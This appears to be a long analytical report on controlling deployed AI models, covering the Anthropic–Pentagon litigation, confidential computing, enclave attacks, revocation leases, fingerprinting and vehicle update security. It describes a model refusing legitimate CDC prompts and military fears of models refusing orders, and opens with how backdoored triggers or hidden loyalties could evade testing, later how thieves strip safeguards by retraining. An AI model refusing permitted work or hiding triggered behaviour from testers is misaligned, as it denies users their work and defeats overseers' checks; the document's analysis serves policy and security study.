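Rarer faults take far more tests to find. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, at random. If testers try 3,000 such requests, they have about a 95% chance of catching the fault, because the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. With only 300 requests, that chance rises to about 74%, so they would probably miss the fault.

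That calculation assumes the test prompts resemble the ones that cause trouble. A saboteur would train the model to misbehave only in response to something the tests were unlikely to include, such as the name of a particular operation or a date after the tests had ended. More random tests would hardly help. Inspectors also can't read the weights as they would a program's source code, because the behaviour is spread across billions of unlabelled numbers. A hidden loyalty placed in a model before delivery could pass the same tests. Even an honest developer with full access can miss a fault it isn't looking for, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery.

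The government was right that AI models are opaque. But it offered no evidence that the department's testing was too weak to find vulnerabilities in the versions of Claude it was using, and it reported no findings from its audit. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other "black box" model. If hidden behaviour is the concern, the department needs either better tests for every supplier's models or a reason to trust Anthropic less than other suppliers.

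Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms and then tampered with the model, instead of arguing in public for months. This is a sensible point about deliberate sabotage, but a commander who thinks Anthropic is perfectly honest could still worry that Claude, trained on the company's principles, will refuse an order at a critical moment.

### San Francisco: no back door, no adversary

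Lin ruled against the first designation on 27 August 2026. That designation rested on a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as covering covert acts and hacks, and found that openly refusing a contract term was neither.

This result depended heavily on the technical evidence. Lin found that the department had misunderstood how Claude worked, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked before the designation. Without the claim of a back door, the government could distinguish Anthropic from other suppliers only by the department's lack of "trust" in it, which the government based largely on the company's public statements. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

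The government's conduct also made the fear of sabotage hard to believe, because it kept seeking Anthropic's models. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. None of this proves that the model was safe.

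The ruling struck down the designation but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. It also blocked two much broader measures: Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government had already conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in statute.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had supported the government in the Washington case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. In his view, a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates that uncertainty whether or not it intends harm.

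### Washington: a model that might refuse

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a view closer to Thayer's. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on, weighing possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, cited three main facts in support of the department in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also recently disagreed over whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad, so the department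 could not be sure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

None of these facts depends on Anthropic being able to reach a running copy. The majority described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If a model refuses a task because of its training, the commander loses its help even though no one is controlling it remotely. So the two courts could accept the same account of Anthropic's technical access and still reach opposite results.

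The second designation also rests on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The 2010 law instead refers to "an adversary" who may "otherwise subvert" one. Under a broad reading of the 2018 wording, a supplier that trains limits into its product may be manipulating it, even if it does so openly and with good intentions.

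Anthropic replied that Congress had foreign spies in mind. The examples Congress considered in 2018 were Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation when the law's history supported a different one.

The evidence of refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The incident that the government raised repeatedly in San Francisco took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the CDC to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the repair. The episode shows that Claude's training can interfere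 with legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less and which the department tests before use.

The disagreement about the overseas operation was about the contract, not the technology. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation in a comment to a software contractor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and the government identified no step Anthropic took to stop it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. If so, that was a serious demand, and a general could reasonably refuse to sign a contract that required a phone call during a battle. But the call would have been a legal obligation, and Claude would have kept running without it.

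The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI arguably has more technical control under its Pentagon arrangement than Anthropic had, because it keeps control of its own classifiers. The department can answer that it agreed to OpenAI's terms and not to Anthropic's. That is a good reason to prefer OpenAI as a supplier, but it does little to justify calling only Anthropic a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

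Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the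 September decision keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use it.

### Who does the developer's work

The lack of access that cleared Anthropic of having a back door also prevents it from enforcing its own red lines. The restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance existed only in the contract. If an analyst had used Claude to search the private messages of a million Americans, Anthropic would have received no alert and could not have closed the account. It might have learned of the breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the department itself, and then gone to court.

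Anthropic could also have asked questions, but the dispute shows that asking is risky. Michael's memo cited the executive's question about the overseas operation as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. A developer without telemetry has few other ways to find out how customers use its model, so a customer that punishes questions removes one of the last checks on misuse. A better contract would name someone inside the government with the clearance to review the logs and the authority to investigate complaints. Claude Gov's risk scores could help that reviewer, because they already exist on the customer's side.

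Repairs are slow for a similar reason. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days because it could see users' complaints and change the model directly. On a classified network, Anthropic would first need someone to describe the fault, possibly without revealing the secret task that exposed it. It would then have to train a new model and wait for the department to test it. The department can act faster on its own by reloading an earlier version or changing the system prompt, but only if it has kept the earlier version and has staff who can tell a faulty model from a badly worded request.

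Recall is the hardest of the three jobs. Days after the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. In June, by contrast, Anthropic and Amazon withdrew Fable 5 from the public in less than five hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the department allowed time for its units to find replacements and could presumably have cut off a single system in minutes. But to remove every copy, it first had to find them all. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products, and their trade associations told the court that members did not know which rules applied to work Claude had already helped produce.

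If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a version of Claude on a classified network, it could warn the department and offer a replacement. It could not shut down the faulty version, even if ordered to under the AI Kill Switch Act. Only the department and its contractors could do that, so they would need their own off switch and someone on duty with the authority to use it.

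## Protecting model weights on a customer's own hardware

On a classified network, cleared staff guard the machines that hold a model's weights. A developer that sells to banks, hospitals and foreign governments can't count on such guards, and it may not fully trust the customer either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a thief who copies the weights gets a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for this research agenda ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important task in AI security. Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments to protect a model while it runs.

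Google uses confidential computing to sell Gemini for use on customers' own servers without giving them usable weights. Its documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this product, a model that newer Gemini models surpassed long ago. More models may have become available since April 2026, when Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini on its newer Blackwell chips (Buck, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*).

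### From registration to revocation

Google publishes its hardware requirements, the attestation rules and the 30-minute limit on lost contact, but not how it encrypts Gemini's weights or releases the decryption key. For those parts, the steps below rely on the usual design for such systems and on Google's description of the attestation service in its own cloud.

1. The customer buys the exact server that Google specifies, runs a hardware check on it and sends Google the results, along with the codes that identify the server and its disks. A Google technician then installs the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* sets out this procedure, which tells Google which machine should be asking for the model.
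2. The server downloads the model from Google over the internet. In the usual design the weights arrive encrypted, so someone who copies the disk gets nothing usable.
3. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer, whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor calculates a short code from the software inside, which would come out differently if anybody had altered that software, and signs the code with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
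4. Google's attestation service compares this evidence with the values it expects and with Google's security policies. Certificates from Intel, which makes the processor, confirm that the signature came from a real Intel chip. If everything matches, the service issues signed claims that other servers can check, as Google Cloud explains for its cloud version.
5. The virtual machine presents those claims to a key server, much as a traveller presents a passport. The key server sends back the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
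6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering questions from the customer's local network.
7. The server keeps renewing its attestation, and the virtual machine shuts down if the 30-minute limit passes without contact.

Google could revoke a server's permission by rejecting its next attestation, and the model would stop within about half an hour. This would also work if someone stole the whole server, because the machine would still need Google's approval wherever it was plugged in.

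The customer owns the hardware but has only partial control over it. According to Google Cloud, when the preview began in September 2025, a customer had to ask its Google representative if it wanted to disable one of its own projects on the machine. The model also depends on Intel. The customer must subscribe to Intel's certificate service, give Google the access keys, and let the server contact Intel through the firewall. A prolonged fault at Intel might therefore stop the model even if Google and the customer both want to keep it running.

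### What the protected environment covers

Most of a large model's calculations happen on graphics chips, not on the main processor, so the weights need protection there too. Oesch and colleagues warn that attesting the main processor alone does not verify the chips attached to it. Some designs let an unprotected chip do the heavy arithmetic and then check its results. This can confirm that the results are correct, but the chip still has access to the weights, so anyone who controls it can copy them.

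This problem is harder on phones, drones and other small devices, whose protected memory is usually too small for a whole model. Designers therefore put only some layers of the network inside, and an attacker can copy the rest. If the developer made its private model by adapting a public one, the attacker can also use the public model to help reconstruct the hidden layers. Oesch and colleagues conclude that designers should choose which parts to protect based on what is secret and what an attacker already knows, rather than on which layers are easiest to hide.

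On a customer's premises, the protected environment hides each party's secrets from the other. Nvidia advertises that customers' prompts and training data stay encrypted and that even the infrastructure's operators cannot see them. When the customer is the operator, the same protection hides Google's weights from the customer and prevents the customer from inspecting the software that reads its prompts.

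The customer can at least monitor the traffic leaving its network. Google's firewall instructions require connections for attestation, management, model downloads and a "recitation check service". The name suggests that this service checks whether an answer repeats existing text, but the instructions do not explain what it sends to Google. A hospital would want to know that before entering patients' records. A public log of software versions could help a customer confirm that it is running the same software as everyone else.

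The secrecy also makes faults harder to diagnose. Gekker and colleagues list obstacles that keep companies from using confidential computing, including a lack of monitoring tools that work within the protected environment and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without seeing inside that environment. If Gemini began giving a bank bad answers, Google could not read the prompts and the bank could not examine the model. They would have to work out the cause together from the outputs and whatever operating data the machine reports.

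### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three cheap attacks on the trusted execution environments in Intel processors (SGX and TDX) and AMD processors (SEV-SNP). All three require someone to open the server and connect a small device to its memory.

The equipment for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that the devices for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000. The equipment for TEE.fail can be built from ordinary components for less than $1,000, and SecurityWeek reports that its inventors published the plans. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the core of the server's operating system, but then takes only three minutes.

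| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Products affected | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope. AMD plans no fix; Intel suggests a protection available on newer chips |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Physical access to the memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
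| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the memory and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation for graphics chips | Intel: out of scope. AMD plans no fix. Nvidia acknowledged the problem |

The makers do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access, so it would not enter the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) give the same reason for not planning a fix. The TEE.fail team told Intel about its attack in April 2025,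 Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness it exploits.

The makers' answer is reasonable for a large cloud data centre, where guards, cameras and locked cages keep most people away from the machines. Schneier objects that people with physical access are exactly the threat these environments are supposed to stop. His objection is strongest on a customer's premises, because the building's owner may be the person the developer most needs to keep out.

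The server Google requires appears to be exposed to TEE.fail. It uses DDR5 memory and Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, a fifth-generation chip and so among the processors Intel lists as affected. The owner can open the case at any time. The owner also controls the operating system before Google's technician installs Google's software. During that period, following Google's instructions, the customer starts the machine with Ubuntu Linux and runs the hardware check with full administrator rights. Control of the operating system is harder to get after the installation. Nobody has published an attack on this product, and Google may have defences it has not described.

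Besides reading one server's memory, a successful attacker could forge attestations. Intel accepts that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose the keys that SGX uses to sign them. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce false evidence that an unprotected computer is a protected one. The developer's key server might then accept this evidence and send out the key to the weights. TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's attestation, because it relies on the virtual machine in the main processor. Google's register of machines would help, since the false evidence would have to match a server that Google expected.

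Intel recommends that anyone relying on a remote machine check how well its owner physically protects it, and it offers certificates that can identify the owner. A bank can use these to check that its data is in a reputable cloud company's building, but they help Google less because they would only confirm that the server belongs to the customer. For newer chips, Intel suggests a mode that detects memory tampering as protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not offer this mode as an answer to TEE.fail.

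A seller can also add protection around the chips. The cloud company Cirrascale, for example, sells Gemini on a single air-gapped server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says the model is stored only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*). The company also says the server shuts down if someone tampers with it, according to a trade article on longform.social. These are the seller's claims, and the shutdown helps only if the server detects the tampering.

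The protection on a customer's server is good against a dishonest administrator, a hacker who gets in over the network or a burglar who takes the disks, but much weaker against a skilled owner with time alone in the server room. A developer can still reasonably sell to a hospital, since few hospitals would risk losing the contract and being sued to copy a model. The developer should be more cautious about sending its most dangerous model to a customer that a foreign intelligence service could pressure or infiltrate.

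### How long a permission should last

Google's 30-minute limit requires a constant connection, which many customers cannot guarantee. A developer could instead give each copy a lease of a day or a month. A shorter lease stops an unwanted copy sooner but makes honest customers more likely to lose access when the developer's licence server breaks down.

Suppose each copy renews its lease only when the lease expires. If the developer revokes a copy at a random moment, that copy has on average half its lease left. It keeps running for an average of 12 hours (at most 24) with a 24-hour lease, and an average of 15 days (at most 30) with a 30-day lease.

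Now suppose the licence server fails for six hours, interrupting every copy whose lease expires in that time. With 24-hour leases, 6/24 or 25% of the 1,000 copies stop, which is 250. With 30-day (720-hour) leases, 6/720 or about 0.8% stop, which is eight or nine. The interrupted copies wait three hours on average for the server to return.

The developer can avoid much of this damage by renewing leases early. If a copy with a 24-hour lease renews every 12 hours, it still has 12 hours left at each renewal, so a six-hour outage interrupts nobody. But a revoked copy then runs for 18 hours on average instead of 12, because it has between 12 and 24 hours left when the developer revokes it.

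| Arrangement | Average running time after revocation | Longest running time | Copies that a six-hour outage interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute limit with constant contact | About 30 minutes | About 30 minutes | All |
| 24-hour lease, renewed on expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| 24-hour lease, renewed every 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 30-day lease, renewed on expiry | 15 days | 30 days | About 0.8% |

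The even spread of expiry times may not last. After a six-hour outage, the 250 interrupted copies would renew as soon as the server came back, so their leases would expire together a day later. A brief second fault at that moment would stop them all again. The developer could prevent this by varying the length of each lease slightly. The developer must also prevent the machine's owner from extending a lease by setting back the clock.

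The right lease length depends on what the model does and why the developer might want to revoke it. A month is a long time to wait for a lease to expire if a copy is helping someone attack a power grid, but it may be acceptable if a customer has only stopped paying. A hospital may need a long lease even for a powerful model. Alternatively, the developer could let an expired copy keep doing a few essential tasks, so that losing contact would not stop all of its work at once.

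A lease also gives power to whoever controls the licence server. A government could order the developer to stop renewing leases for customers in one country, or an attacker could knock the server offline. With 24-hour leases renewed on expiry, every affected copy would stop within a day. The model would run normally until its lease ended, so customers would get no warning from it.

European buyers worried about such an order will want a longer allowance. Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate for customers who want their data under local control, but has given no date. According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, a local operator can keep that service running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google and can block updates. Customers and local partners can also hold the main encryption keys for their data outside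 Google's systems. If Google gives Gemini the same 12-month allowance, European customers would have up to a year to find a replacement after an order like the one of June 2026. A copy that Google needed to withdraw for safety reasons could also run for a year, unless the local operator agreed to stop it.

None of these leases, whether 30 days or 24 hours long, stops a thief who has already extracted the decrypted weights from using them. The software around the model enforces the lease by checking for permission and stopping without it, but the thief can load the weights into other software that doesn't check. Revoking the compromised server's permission can't disable the stolen copy, though it may still keep the thief from getting the next version.

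### Models that need a particular chip

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves useless on the wrong hardware. A hardware-locked model calculates correctly only with a secret key that the device holds, so someone who copies the file to another computer gets a model that gives wrong answers. Unlike ordinary encryption, this method does not require the device to decrypt the weights into a usable form before running them.

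One design of this kind, called HPNN, dates from 2020. In 2024, another team recovered information about a locked model's key without reading it from the chip. The team used the model's structure, its locked weights and the scores it returned in answer to queries. Oesch and colleagues conclude that keeping the key secret is not enough. They add that a lock might stop someone who only copies the file, but not someone who works out usable weights from it or keeps using the original device.

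Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and run the whole model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Today's trusted execution environments sit on general-purpose machines with operating systems, drivers and dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as a prompt to answer. The weights would also never enter ordinary memory outside the enclosure, where the 2025 attacks read or altered data.

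The module would store the weights in memory that the chip can write to only once. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would use separate memory, and fixed connections would prevent the chip from copying weights into it. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip tried an operation not needed to answer prompts. A simpler chip would improve the chance of proving mathematically that it cannot leak the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

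Banks and governments already use sealed devices called hardware security modules, but these mostly protect short cryptographic keys and do simple calculations with them. A secure weight module would have to enclose a whole AI chip, which is more powerful and produces much more heat. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the security should reduce the model's speed by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance that can withstand a well-funded state will take between 18 months and four years, and the complete module is probably several years away.

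The module could also make updates harder. A developer that finds a fault needs to replace the weights. If the module's store accepts weights only once, it would need a safe way to erase and reload them, or the customer would need a new device. The designers must also decide who holds the keys. In current systems the chip's maker holds them by default. If the developer held them instead, it could control the module without depending on Intel or Nvidia, but customers would depend on the developer even more.

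Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because a customer could still train another model on its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return only the most likely words instead of detailed probabilities, hide the model's reasoning, add a little noise or flag suspicious patterns of questions. These measures may make the model less useful to honest customers. Cryptographers spent decades proving that a security module can use a key without revealing it, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work for AI models.

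Protecting weights from theft also does not stop other kinds of attack. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 studies of models that run on phones and similar devices. Half of the proposed defences, but only a quarter of the attacks, concerned model theft. About a third of the attacks used inputs designed to fool the model, and the review found no defence aimed at those. An attacker who cannot copy a drone's weights may still be able to make the drone misread its camera images.

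### Tracing a stolen copy

A developer that cannot prevent theft may still want to know which customer's copy leaked. It can hide a watermark in the weights, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious model appears on the internet, the developer can ask it the secret question and check for that answer. A watermark shared by all copies shows only who made the model, so tracing a leak requires a different mark in each customer's copy, called a fingerprint.

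A thief may be able to remove or obscure a fingerprint by retraining the model, deleting some of its connections or distilling it into a new one. Two dishonest customers could also compare their copies to find the numbers that differ, which could reveal the fingerprint. A fingerprint must survive these attacks without ever pointing to the wrong customer, because a false match could lead the developer to cut off or sue an innocent customer, such as a hospital.

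The thief could also alter the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose a neuron in a simple network receives a total of 3 and passes it on unchanged, and the next connection multiplies it by 4 to give 12. If the thief doubles all the weights leading into the neuron and halves the weight on the connection leading out, the neuron receives 6 and the next connection multiplies it by 2, which still gives 12. The thief can also reorder the neurons, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Reordering works more generally than doubling, which works only with some types of neuron. A mark that depends on particular numbers in particular places might not survive either change.

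Defenders can use the same trick. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a device could rearrange its weights each time it starts, or even before each answer. An attacker who tries to reconstruct the weights from the chip's power use usually has to average many measurements, which is harder if the order of the weights keeps changing. But the rearranged weights are still a complete, working model, so rearranging them doesn't stop an attacker who can copy them all at once. It also complicates attestation, because a simple check that the weights match the approved file would fail every time.

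A fingerprint doesn't prevent anyone from using the model. It is most useful against a company with a reputation, a contract and assets to lose, which may decide not to copy the weights for fear of being caught. It does little against an intelligence service that runs the model in secret, because the developer may never get to test that copy with the secret question, and a government that has stolen a model is unlikely to respond to a lawsuit.

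### What Claude should do if someone steals it

The model's own behaviour is a last line of defence that needs no connection to the developer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and priorities the company tries to train into the model. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should openly stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. It should not obey the thief merely because the thief controls the computer.

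Under the constitution, even a stolen copy of Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, try to copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic does not want to train Claude to do these things under any circumstances, partly because Claude could be wrong about who is legitimately in charge and sabotage a legitimate owner. Claude may therefore resist a thief only by refusing to help, and Anthropic cannot count on a stolen copy to report where it is.

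Claude may also never detect the theft. A thief decides what goes into the system prompt and what the model can look up, and can give it ordinary programming tasks. A missing connection to Anthropic does not prove theft, because Claude has also run legitimately on classified networks where Anthropic could not reach it. The rule is more likely to work if the thief is careless, or if Claude can search the news and finds reports of the theft that match its own situation.

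The rule could also hurt legitimate customers. If Claude believed any user who said its weights had been stolen, a prankster could stop it from working for a hospital, and an enemy could try the same on a military system. The constitution reduces that risk by requiring strong evidence. A general who already feared that Claude might refuse an order would still want to test whether forged documents or a false news report could persuade it to stop.

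Retraining is the greatest weakness. Gekker and colleagues note that researchers have removed safeguards with relatively few training examples while keeping the models' full capabilities. That research concerned safeguards in general, so it does not prove that a thief could remove this particular rule as easily. But Claude's willingness to refuse a thief is stored in the same weights that the thief can change, and under the constitution Claude should not resist retraining. A group that can steal a frontier model and afford the hardware to run it can probably afford that much extra training.

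## Cars and robots that are updated remotely

Google's server for Gemini shuts down if it loses contact with Google for half an hour. A car can't work that way, because its owner expects it to start even after weeks in an underground garage. Makers of cars and robots therefore usually let the machines run offline and send corrections when they reconnect. A bad update can injure people, since the updated software may steer, brake or move a robot's arm.

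Self-driving cars often need software corrections. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates. Waymo corrected the fleet within weeks by sending new software over the air. Amazon's Zoox halted its robotaxis in one city after a collision, and an update allowed it to resume.

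### How a car checks an update

Uptane is an open standard for securing software updates to road vehicles. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run parts such as the brakes and door locks and often come from different suppliers. Uptane divides the signing of their software among several keys, kept in different places, to limit the damage if somebody steals one.

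The manufacturer runs two servers. The image repository holds the software and gives every car the same information. People manage it and typically add software every two weeks or every month, so they can keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The director repository decides which software each car should install. It has to answer cars immediately, so it runs automatically and most of its keys stay online, where a hacker who breaks into the server can use them.

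Each repository has four signing roles:

- The root role lists the valid keys for all four roles and can replace a stolen one.
- The targets role identifies each piece of software by its size and its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
- The snapshot role records which lists of software belong to the current release, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp role shows whether there is anything new.

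An update then goes through six steps:

1. The car's main update computer sends the director a signed list of the software on each control unit.
2. The director looks up the car in its inventory, works out which versions are compatible and signs instructions for that car.
3. The car gets the time from a secure source and checks that the director's signatures are valid and have not expired.
4. The car fetches the image repository's signed description of the same software and compares it with the director's. The size and hash must match, as must the hardware type and release number if the manufacturer uses them.
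5. The car downloads the software and calculates the hash itself, to confirm that it received the right file.
6. The control unit installs the software when it is safe to do so, for instance when the car is parked, and reports which version it now has.

The release number protects against attackers who send cars old software. Suppose release 7 has a security hole that release 8 closes. An attacker could try to reopen the hole by sending release 7 again, since its signatures are still valid. But a car that has release 8 rejects any release with a lower number.

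The same rule restricts the manufacturer. If release 8 turns out to brake too late, the manufacturer can't send release 7 again, the way OpenAI reloaded an older version of GPT-4o. It has to reissue the old code as release 9, preferably keeping release 8's security fix. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend that a car also keep its previous version on board, so that it can switch back at once if an update fails. The manufacturer then has to decide how long the car may switch back, because the previous version may contain the security hole that the update closed.

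An attacker who controls a car's connection could also keep sending it an old message that no update is available. Uptane therefore requires every signed message to expire. Its deployment advice suggests an expiry of about a day for the director's timestamp and a year for the root role's list of keys. The car keeps running after a message expires, unlike a model whose lease has run out. The expiry is only a warning that somebody may be withholding updates.

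The protection that remains after a theft depends on which keys the thief has:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still protects the car |
|---|---|---|
| The director's online keys | Choose which genuine software a car installs, including versions that don't work together | Units that check both repositories reject the attacker's own software |
| One supplier's signing key | Sign malicious software for that supplier's parts | The attacker must also get it into the image repository and make the director select it |
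| One of eight root keys | Nothing, if the manufacturer requires five signatures | The other keyholders can replace the stolen key |
| The director's keys and enough of the image repository's offline keys | Install anything | Nothing in Uptane |
| The system that builds the software | Get genuine signatures on malicious software | Nothing in Uptane, which leaves this threat to other tools |

Requiring five of eight signatures also protects the manufacturer against accidents, since it can lose three keys and still sign.

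The smallest control units are the weakest point. Some can check only the director's signature, so an attacker who has that key and can reach the car's internal network could install malicious software on them. These units also cannot securely receive notice over the air that the manufacturer has replaced a key. After a serious key theft, Uptane advises manufacturers to have owners bring their cars to a dealer, because it is hard to confirm that a compromised unit has accepted a remote repair. For a carmaker with a million cars on the road, these appointments would take months.

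### Sending an update to a few cars first

A valid signature shows who approved an update but not whether it works. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe how operators of self-driving cars look for faults before a full release. They test the new software on recorded sensor data and in millions of simulated situations. They may then run it on real cars in "shadow mode", without letting it control them. Next, a small group of cars drives with the new software while engineers watch their telemetry. If nothing goes wrong, the operator extends the update to one city and then to several.

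Suppose a manufacturer has a million cars, and an update contains a fault that occurs on average once a day for every 10,000 cars on the road. If the manufacturer first sends the update to 1% of the fleet, or 10,000 cars, for two days, it should expect to see the fault twice. If the occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none is e⁻², or about 14%. After a full release, the fault would occur 100 times a day.

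A fault ten times rarer would probably escape the same trial:

| | Once per 10,000 vehicle-days | Once per 100,000 vehicle-days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events in two days on 1% of the fleet | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of seeing none | 14% | 82% |
| Events per day after full release | 100 | 10 |
| Length of trial on 1% needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | 3 days | 30 days |

The manufacturer could find the rarer fault in three days instead of 30 by updating 10% of the fleet first, but more cars would then be at risk while it investigated. OpenAI took about three days to decide to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. A carmaker that took as long to respond to the more common fault would have about three more events if 1% of its cars had the update, and about 300 if all of them did.

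The engineers also have to work out whether the update caused an event. Suppose the old software already caused needless hard braking once per 10,000 vehicle-days, and the update doubles the rate. The two-day trial would produce four events on average instead of two. But the old software alone would produce four or more in about one such trial in seven, so four events would be weak evidence. With 10% of the fleet, the update would produce 40 events on average instead of 20, and the old software alone would almost never produce that many. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest automated monitors that compare updated cars with the rest and halt the release when the difference is statistically significant.

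A slow release is riskier when the update closes a security hole. Once the first 10,000 cars have the update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what changed, and may learn how to attack the other 990,000. A manufacturer could reasonably shorten the trial for an urgent security update and accept a higher chance of missing a fault.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently in each car. Some faults appear only in rare conditions that affect a whole city at once, so a two-day trial in normal traffic would not reveal them, however many cars took part.

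### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped mid-journey, and videos showed several in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends Waymo a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

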